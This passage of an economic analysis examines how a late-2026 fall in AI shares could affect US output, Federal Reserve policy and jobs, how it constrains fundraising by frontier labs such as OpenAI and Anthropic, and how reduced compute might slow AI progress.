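The IMF's 0.4 points come to about $480 billion, since world output is roughly $120 trillion. The wealth effect would reduce output by about as much if American households lost $10 trillion, from a fall of about 20% in all US shares, and the Fed did nothing. The IMF's scenario probably assumes a smaller fall in shares, since it also includes tighter credit. The comparison is rough because the IMF gives poorer countries more weight than their share of dollar output. The IMF expects a worse crash to do most of its damage in the US and Asia. It also says AI could raise world output by 0.3% in 2026 if the promised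 productivity gains start to arrive.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had recently raised its forecasts for world growth as the economy coped with high energy prices, according to a headline carried by Perwitasari. Neither the OECD nor the Bank of England seems to treat a long fall in AI shares as the most likely outcome.

### What the Federal Reserve can do

All the estimates of a wealth effect hold only if the Fed does not respond. If it cuts interest rates when shares fall, cheaper mortgages and car loans can encourage spending that replaces what shareholders cut. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues note that a strong wealth effect could then fail to show up in national statistics, which may be why studies of national data have disagreed about it for decades.

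The crash of 2000 shows how much interest rate cuts can help. The Fed first cut rates on 3 January 2001, between scheduled meetings, and kept cutting all year. A recession began in March, and share prices kept falling until October 2002. Household spending grew throughout the recession, helped by tax rebates and cheap car loans. But companies had already built too many networks and bought too many computers, so they did not buy more when rates fell. Employers kept cutting jobs until the summer of 2003, by which time about 2.7 million were gone.

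| | January 2001 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main US index, below its record | 16% | 6.7% |
| Fed's interest rate before the next move | 6.5% | 3.75–4% |
| Next move | A cut of half a point | Almost certainly a rise of a quarter point |
| Inflation without food and energy | Near 2% | 3.4% in May |
| Unemployment | 4.2% | 4% |

The Fed could cut interest rates by nearly as much as it did in 2001, but inflation makes that harder. Inflation has been above the Fed's 2% target for almost six years (Irwin, 2026, *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*), and it rose again in 2026. Many investors believe in a "Fed put," meaning that the Fed will cut rates whenever markets fall far enough. Irwin lists four episodes this century when market turbulence led to easier policy, in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019. In 2016 and 2019, inflation was persistently below target, so easing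 carried little risk for the Fed.

The AI boom has contributed to the inflation. According to Newsquawk, most policymakers thought in June that growth was running faster than the economy could sustain, partly because of AI investment, and that this could keep inflation high. A crash would therefore remove one reason for raising rates. But while the boom's effect on prices is visible now, the full effect of a crash on spending would take up to two years to appear. If the Fed waited until the jobs figures weakened, its cuts would come late and then take time to work.

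In October, the Federal Reserve held its rate at 3.75–4% by ten votes to two, and both dissenters wanted a rise, according to Eastmoney's *美联储10月会议纪要* (2026). One was governor Lisa Cook (Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). Most of those who voted to hold wanted more time, partly to see whether demand for AI investment would last and how financing conditions would change, but almost all of them expected further rises.

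The sell-off did little to change expectations of further interest rate rises. On 4 December, traders expected a rise on 9 December and put the odds of another in January at 63%, down from 70% a day earlier, according to Perwitasari. Economists polled before the jobs report also thought another rise in early 2027 likely, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026). Tim Duy, an economist at SGH Macro Advisors quoted by Irwin, thought markets would have to fall "considerably more" severely to stop rises in January and March.

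A fall of 40% would almost certainly prompt the Fed to respond. A decline of 15–20% that dragged on while inflation stayed near 4% would be harder to handle, because the Fed might not respond for months. The wealth effect would then reduce spending at close to full strength, so a moderate crash could do more harm per dollar lost than a severe one.

Congress could also act, as it did with tax cuts in 2001. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, with a Republican president. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects them to propose hiring incentives and money for training, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Such programs would take months to pass and longer to have an effect. The IMF warned in April that larger deficits could push up long-term interest rates, which would partly cancel out the help if Congress borrowed more.

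### The November jobs report

On 4 December the US government reported that employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also lowered its figure for new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000, and for October from 165,000 to 144,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The report came two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, so the two could easily seem connected.

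The broad losses of 16 to 20 November came too late to affect most employers' answers to the survey, which counts people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. On 12 November the main index had fallen only modestly from its record, and Nvidia's chief executive was just resigning.

November's payroll shortfall was also too large for the fall in share prices to explain. The county study's estimates imply that a 6.7% fall, if it lasted and the Fed did nothing, would eventually eliminate between 250,000 and 370,000 American jobs. The higher figure allows for the growth in share wealth since 2015. Spread over seven quarters, the losses would average 12,000 to 18,000 jobs a month, with fewer at the start, whereas November's payrolls were nearly 100,000 below forecasts. The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 in either direction, so payrolls could easily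 have risen by a respectable amount that month. Payrolls had also fallen in February and July, when the market was not in a correction.

The job figures point to causes other than share prices. The wealth effect should appear first in shops, restaurants and homebuilding. Retailers did cut 6,000 jobs, but transport and warehousing companies cut 13,000 and government 12,000, while manufacturers added 13,000, according to Xinhua. Unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, because the labor force shrank by 178,000. Unemployment normally rises when customers spend less. Slow hiring alongside falling unemployment suggests there are fewer people to hire, and immigration has dropped sharply.

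Dean Baker thinks AI is in a bubble, but he did not blame it for the November job losses. He told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that employers might be holding back because of inflation and high interest rates. That is also plausible, and if it is right, the coming rate rise is more worrying than the fall in shares.

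None of this rules out a small effect from the stock market. The government publishes detailed county payroll records about half a year after each quarter ends, so by the autumn of 2027 economists could repeat the comparison of counties for the first months after the sell-off. If restaurants and homebuilders cut staff in those months in counties where people own a lot of shares, but not elsewhere, falling share prices would be a likely cause.

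## How market mood decides what AI labs can raise

After share prices fall, households take about two years to adjust their spending fully, but an AI lab that depends on investors can run into trouble within weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December it had lowered both figures, had secured only about $11 billion and was giving investors more time, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal 2026). Yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale that autumn, during the main US index's worst week in more than 18 months. A fall in AI shares makes fundraising harder for every lab, but much harder for some than for others.

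### From share prices to private valuations

Private companies have no daily market price, so investors often value them by comparison with a listed company in the same business. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $67.8 billion annualized. Its listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, roughly $22 for each dollar of annualized revenue. At that ratio OpenAI, with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, would be worth $1.1 trillion. If Anthropic's shares halved, an investor using this method would offer half as much for OpenAI, even if nothing had changed at OpenAI.

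What investors will pay also depends on the price at which they expect to sell. A fund that wants a 20% return and expects a lab to list in a year at $1.5 trillion can invest at a valuation of up to $1.25 trillion today. If falling markets lead it to expect a listing at $1.2 trillion, its limit drops to $1 trillion.

When stocks fall, some investors have to stop buying, whatever the price. A pension fund with $100 billion might allow itself to hold at most 10% in private companies, and already hold that much. Suppose its other investments drop by a fifth, from $90 billion to $72 billion. Managers revise the value of private holdings slowly, so these would still be counted at about $10 billion, which is now about 12% of the fund. The fund is then over its limit and can't join a lab's new funding round. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, borrows against the shares it owns, so it can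 borrow less when they fall.

In *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (2008), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied how closely American venture investors, who buy stakes in young private companies, followed the stock market from 1975 to 1998. They measured the market's mood in each industry by how many companies had recently listed and how highly investors valued listed companies relative to their assets. When these measures rose, the venture firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most. Their extra investments were about as likely to succeed as the others, meaning that the startup later listed or found a buyer. The economists concluded that experienced investors were responding sensibly to better opportunities.

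If the pattern also holds when AI shares fall, the investors who know AI best would cut back the most. But the data end before the dot-com crash, and the typical deal was tiny compared with a $20 billion round.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, followed startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in years when money was plentiful were more likely to fail, but the ones that reached the stock market were worth more when they listed. The ones that listed also produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

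The evidence suggests that plentiful money itself led investors to take bigger risks in those years, rather than better ideas attracting more money. To check this, the economists used the sums that pension funds and other institutions had recently given to buyout funds, which buy established companies. Institutions tend to raise their spending on buyouts and startups together, for reasons that have little to do with how good the startups are, and the result held up under this test.

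Their explanation is that a startup usually needs several rounds of funding, and each investor depends on others to pay for the next one. In a cold market, an investor who doubts that anyone will fund the company next year has good reason not to invest this year, even if the company is sound. Frontier labs are unusually vulnerable to this because they plan to lose money for years. In July OpenAI showed investors a plan to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, according to Dina. Anyone who bought shares under that plan was also betting that other investors would keep buying.

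### What changes in the deals

OpenAI's latest round shrank in stages as AI shares fell.

| 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation | Money promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (an earlier round) | – | – | $122 billion |
| September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | – |
| Late October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | – |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Less than $15 billion |
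| Start of December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion |

The March figure comes from EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks sold off. Nobody had paid the $1.4 trillion asking price, so cutting it cost existing shareholders nothing directly. It is more worrying that OpenAI seems to have added little to the round in a month when AI shares fell steeply. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) already put the sum secured at about $11 billion on 2 November.

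The remaining investors are unrepresentative of the market. Backers from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-supported fund MGX, are likely to put in the most, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in their region. They may therefore be investing to develop a data center industry as well as to own a stake in a lab. OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to wealthy individuals, but a financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

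A lab can also keep its headline price by offering investors better terms. One common concession is the right to be repaid before other shareholders. Suppose an investor pays $20 billion for 10% of a lab, which values the lab at $200 billion, and a rival later buys the lab for $80 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would get $8 billion and the other shareholders would get $72 billion. With the right to be repaid first, the investor would get its $20 billion back and the others would get $60 billion.

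Other investors negotiate a guaranteed gain. When the payments company Square went public in 2015, it sold shares at $9. Investors in its last private funding round had paid about $15.46 a share and had been promised a gain of at least 20%, so Square had to give them about 10 million extra shares, which reduced its other owners' stakes.

Terms like these make private valuations hard to interpret. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined the legal filings of 135 American startups that investors had valued at $1 billion or more. They estimated that the announced valuations were on average 48% too high, because they were calculated as if every share had the same protections as the newest ones. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed its round or published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.25 trillion valuation is due to such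 protections.

Investors can also pay in stages. In April 2026 Alphabet agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion upfront and $30 billion depending on milestones, according to Caproasia. This limits what the investor loses if the lab disappoints. But much of the announced sum may never arrive, and a milestone tied to sales or to the lab's valuation would be hardest to reach in a slump.

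Labs can wait for a better market before listing, but they may run out of cash before the market recovers. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counted 311 conventional US listings in 2021 and only 38 in 2022, when the Nasdaq composite fell by a third. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, Dina (2026) reports that people close to the company's current round described it as an "opportunistic" bridge to that listing. If the listing is delayed, the money from this round will have to last longer.

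Lower share prices also make it more expensive to keep staff. OpenAI's stock pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. If employees lost faith in the shares and OpenAI had to pay them in cash instead, that would add more than $10 billion a year to the $40 billion it already expects to burn in 2027.

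The payments company Stripe had a similar problem in 2023. It raised about $6.5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, down from $95 billion two years earlier, mostly to buy shares from staff and cover taxes on their stock. Stripe's valuation later recovered, but few companies can afford to spend billions on existing employees' stock.

### Two labs in the same weeks

Anthropic priced its shares on the evening of 18 November at $83, above its planned range, and raised the number on sale by almost a fifth to 980 million, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The $81.3 billion it brought in was the largest listing ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. (The Financial Times puts Anthropic's total above $100 billion, which may include other shares sold at the same time.)

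Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They rose that day while the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. On 20 November they fell 9.1% to $88.30 along with the rest of the AI sector, but were still 6% above the offer price.

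| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating loss, counting stock pay | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |
| Valuation offered to investors in the autumn | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| New money | $81.3 billion | About $11 billion |

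The revenue figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). They slightly overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because OpenAI excludes its partners' share of some sales and Anthropic doesn't. But this accounting difference can't explain why OpenAI's losses are more than 20 times as large as Anthropic's. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

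OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stopped growing. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates this figure by adding income from active subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products over a year. A flat figure therefore suggests that existing customers are not using its products more. OpenAI says that its advertising is growing quickly and that its annualized sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter.

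The contrast between the two labs is good evidence that investors were choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning all of them. It is weaker evidence about why they chose Anthropic. They may have preferred it because its losses were far smaller, or because they could sell its shares the next day, while buyers of OpenAI's shares have to wait for a listing that may be delayed.

OpenAI had wanted to close its funding round before Anthropic listed because the two compete for money from similar investors. Anthropic's listing, SpaceX's listing and a $26.5 billion sale by the memory maker SK Hynix in July together raised about $183 billion from investors in under six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The state of OpenAI's own round suggests that this was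 true of only some AI shares.

The market's mood affected Anthropic too. The Financial Times reported that people had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, the same 980 million shares would have raised about $108 billion, so a cooler market may have cost the company and its selling shareholders roughly $27 billion. But the $2 trillion expectation may only have been optimism, and the $1.5 trillion valuation was still far above the $965 billion at which private investors had bought shares in May.

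Reports of the share price after the listing conflict. Forlini put the shares 45% above the offer price on 4 December, or about $120 each. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reported a company value of $1.4 trillion two days earlier, slightly less than at the listing. Leaving out staff options and other promised shares gives a lower company value, which could account for much of the gap. The higher price fits better with the Associated Press's report that the shares reached a new peak on 4 December. If the higher price is right, investors became keener on one frontier lab in the same fortnight that they refused another.

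### How long the money lasts

A $20 billion funding round would give OpenAI about 1.8 quarters of runway, the time a company can keep operating on the cash it has. OpenAI's operating loss is $13.5 billion a quarter, but $2.6 billion of that is stock pay, which uses no cash. Its expected cash burn for 2026, $45 billion, gives about the same runway.

But OpenAI already has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Fortune. The source did not specify whether all of that is cash or assets OpenAI can sell quickly. If it is, the money would last for years. The table shows how long under three assumptions.

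| Cash burned per year | Basis | $130 billion lasts | With another $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | 3.3 years | 3.8 years |
| $56 billion | Average in the July plan for 2026–2030 | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| $95 billion | The 2027 forecast, if revenue is $50 billion instead of $105 billion | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |

OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027 to about $105 billion. The last row assumes that sales stay at their present pace while spending goes ahead as planned, so OpenAI has to cover the $55 billion shortfall from its cash. In practice OpenAI would save something by serving fewer requests, and it would surely cut other costs. Still, its runway is almost two years shorter in the last row than in the first, while the whole $20 billion round adds between two and six months. Slow sales are a much bigger threat to OpenAI than a failed round,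 though they would also make investors less likely to invest.

The forecasts are also uncertain. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned. It missed its forecast by that much in a year when money was easy to raise, so it could miss again when raising money is harder.

### What new money costs the owners

A funding round reduces existing owners' share of the company. HedgeCo.Net describes OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation as post-money, which means it includes the cash investors are putting in. The new investors' $20 billion would therefore buy 1.6% of the company. At half the valuation, $625 billion, it would buy 3.2%. An owner with 5% before the round would have 4.92% afterward in the first case and 4.84% in the second.

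For a round of this size, finding willing investors therefore matters far more than the price. Raising $20 billion at half its old valuation does a lab's owners little harm, but being unable to raise it at any price may force the lab to cancel projects. For the same reason, the slow progress of OpenAI's round is more informative than the cut in its valuation.

Valuation matters much more over several years of fundraising. Raising the whole $278 billion in OpenAI's July plan at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would give new investors about 22% of the company, compared with 44% at $625 billion. Selling the shares in stages, at changing prices, would alter these figures, but lower valuations would still give new investors a larger share.

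OpenAI has reasons to avoid a lower share price, even though halving the price costs little in a small round. A lower price would reduce the value of every employee's shares and might give earlier investors extra shares under their protections. It would also weaken OpenAI's position when it lists. Two investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improves soon. OpenAI can use its existing cash to wait, which is sensible if the mood recovers within a year but expensive otherwise.

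Borrowing is a poor substitute for selling shares. OpenAI's debt is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and it doesn't yet have profits to pay the regular interest that lenders want. Anthropic also plans to borrow, but from a stronger position. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion before the listing, which would bring its total to about $210 billion. That would last for decades at the operating loss of its latest quarter, though its future computing bills will be much larger.

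### Labs that do not need to ask

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams don't hold funding rounds because search and advertising pay for them. Their budgets depend on whether their parent companies' managers and shareholders will accept lower cash flow. Shareholders can object strongly, as they did when Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October after its results.

Meta's experience in 2022 suggests how a parent company would react to a longer fall. Its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could have ignored them, but Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022. A few months later, it lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2023 by about a tenth, from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. A lab with a rich parent would probably get a smaller budget in a crash, but it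 is unlikely to lose all its funding.

SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, falls between the two groups. It has rocket and satellite internet businesses to help pay for AI, and it raised $75 billion when it listed. Its shares rose nearly 50% in their first three days and fell below the offer price within a month, according to NPR, which shows how quickly market mood can change. SpaceX also rents data centers to Anthropic under a deal worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If Anthropic ran short of money, its competitor SpaceX would lose a large customer.

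Chinese labs depend much less on American investors. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that financed its early work. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and each raised roughly $600 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. Share prices in Hong Kong still matter to them, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy even when they have the money. But a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars can find new investors or local government help more easily than one that spends tens of billions.

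### Bills that do not fall with the share price

A company that can't raise money normally spends less, but AI labs have less room to do so because they have promised to buy computing power years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not anyone uses its models. Its customers have committed to far less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver.

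$475 billion is seven years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. If it fell due evenly over ten years, the length of the Amazon contract, Anthropic would owe $47.5 billion a year, about 70% of its annualized revenue. That share should fall because Anthropic's sales are growing quickly. The company is also trying to move large customers onto multiyear contracts with minimum payments, but these are hardest to sell in a downturn, when customers most want to be free to leave.

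OpenAI has commitments of about the same size but less revenue. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts them at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's current revenue and well above its revenue forecast for 2027. The payments probably rise over time, and OpenAI may be able to delay some of them, but the plan needs both rapid growth and willing investors.

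Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If this continues, a new competitor could rent chips for less than labs that signed long contracts during the boom.

Suppliers might agree to change the terms. A cloud company that insisted on full payment could bankrupt the lab and be left with empty data centers, so accepting less money over a longer period may be its best option. In some cases the supplier's own lenders would also have to agree, and they have less to gain from the lab's survival.

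### Who might rescue a lab

The labs' partners have the strongest reason to help them. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025 and expects to collect $250 billion from it for computing. Microsoft could also afford to help, since OpenAI burns about $11 billion of cash a quarter and Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over in its latest quarter after paying for its data centers. It would probably offer cheaper computing or later payment before it offered cash, because lending idle servers costs it little. But partners would be asking their shareholders to support an unprofitable lab just as those shareholders were losing faith in AI. Amazon and Alphabet also had no spare cash flow in the third quarter.

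A lab could also sell itself. Richer companies have already absorbed some small labs. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was much larger, but Elon Musk controlled both companies. Very few buyers could afford OpenAI even at half its present valuation, and regulators would probably object to most of them.

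A low share price can expose an ordinary company to a hostile takeover, but nobody can buy Anthropic against its founders' wishes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The founders could still agree to a sale.

Government rescue has been a sensitive subject since November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the government might guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking such a guarantee. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted one for its data centers, and that if it failed, other companies would carry on. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the US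 had several leading labs and that others would replace any that failed.

Sacks's argument works for a single failure but less well for a crash that cuts off money to all the labs at once, especially if they owe money to the same cloud companies. Supporters of a rescue could then argue that the US would otherwise fall behind China, or that government agencies and millions of businesses had come to rely on the models. The government has also shown it will invest in technology companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants that Intel was already due to receive.

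The case against a bailout is that investors who expect one take bigger risks, and taxpayers cover the losses on investments whose gains would have gone to shareholders. The politics were unfavorable even before the midterm elections, and the results made them worse. In October the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that its listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Help might more plausibly come as large government contracts, tax credits or loans for power plants, which lawmakers find easier to defend than a direct payment to a lab. A foreign government could act sooner, and Emirati money has already gone into OpenAI's round, but Washington might not welcome a foreign government as the main owner of a frontier lab.

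Without a rescue, a lab could keep operating in bankruptcy. American law lets a company stay in business while a court works out what it can pay, as several large airlines did in the 2000s, and lets it cancel contracts it can no longer afford. The lab could go on selling its models with a smaller computing bill, and the cloud companies would join its other creditors in trying to recover what they could of the rest.

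## Whether less money would slow AI development

A lab that can't raise money still has its chips, its staff and the models it has already trained. A fall in AI shares would slow the technology only if less funding left labs with less computing power (compute), and this led to fewer experiments, smaller training runs and so weaker models than would otherwise have appeared. Each step takes time, and labs can make up part of the loss along the way. Croucher thinks AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. That depends mostly on how much compute matters to progress, and researchers' estimates of this differ widely.

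### From funding to computing power

Chips and buildings take so long to deliver that a crash would hardly affect their supply at first. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates how long a lab waits between deciding to spend and using what it bought.

| What the money buys | Typical spending | Wait |
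|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits also delay the effect of a spending cut. A data center started in 2026 will probably still open in 2027 or 2028, although a lab that stops renting chips loses them at once.

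Lenders have already promised money for some of these projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and another $15.2 billion for five data centers. They pay out the chip loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stops paying.

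Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the plan, so lenders were relying on growth that had not happened yet. In August 2026, two months before the stock market peaked, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This is good evidence about 2027, because the contracts already exist, but poor evidence about 2029. By November, some lenders were refusing to lend to neoclouds.

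The hyperscalers could cut back without harming today's customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted that some of their spending goes on future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts. Shareholders might even welcome cuts. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on 14 September 2026, amid fears of an AI slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Investors apparently thought the big chip buyers could profit by buying fewer chips.

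Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far add up to only about five times the latest quarter's sales. Even if sales then stopped growing, another year at that level would nearly double the total. The table shows this calculation for a crash at the end of 2026, without subtracting retired chips.

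| Chip sales after the crash | Growth in total compute, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Stay at the latest level | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Fall by half and stay there | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |

Even if chip sales halved, the world would have about 40% more AI compute a year later. The slower growth would probably not begin until the second half of 2027, since buyers have already ordered chips for months ahead.

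### What labs would cut

Labs use compute both to serve customers and to do research. A lab short of money has a strong reason to keep serving customers, because they pay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a lab might divide its compute: 64% for research meant to make models more capable, 19% for customers, 4% for checking for misuse, 4% for other research, and 7% idle. If this lab gave up 30% of its total compute and took it all from capabilities research, that research would shrink from 64% of the original total to 34%, or by almost half. The percentages are illustrative, but capabilities research would shrink by a larger share than total compute at any lab that made the whole cut there to protect its customers.

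A lab would have to change its plans even if its spending only stopped growing. Between July and September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Researchers at both companies plan their work around having several times as much compute next year.

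Three things would limit the slowdown. First, labs could make better use of the chips they have. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Labs therefore need fewer chips each year to serve the same number of customers, which leaves more for research.

Second, the leading labs could take over compute that others give up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, organizations other than the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips.

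Third, customers want more computing than the industry can supply, so a lab could earn money from spare chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The later reports of unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents suggest the shortage may be easing.

A change in compute takes several more months to show up in the models people use. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A lab could also hide a cut for a while by protecting its final training runs, which probably use much less compute than the experiments leading up to them. The next model would then come out on time, and the damage would appear in later models.

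### A model of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by the nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

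Their model has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In symbols, Y = F(A × C).
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.
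3. If E grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into growing at λ/β times that rate.
4. The growth rate of the time horizon is then γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of research compute. Here γ measures how much the time horizon rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. The time horizon therefore grows almost as fast as research compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Nearly half the benefit of extra compute comes from the experiments it makes possible. In this model, better algorithms can't replace compute because researchers need compute to find them.

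To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of downloadable models. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line that flattened slightly for the largest models, and one slope fitted both families well. They don't regard the test as decisive, because it covers only two families.

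The forecast is based on OpenAI's plans for compute spending through 2030, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long task in 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that point in 2033. It would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder goals are delayed more because AI would reach them after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening line suggests they may, the delays would be longer.

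OpenAI's plan assumed slower growth without a crash. The table applies the model to the cases from the chip sales table. It assumes that the time horizon grows as fast as a lab's research compute, as it roughly did at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025.

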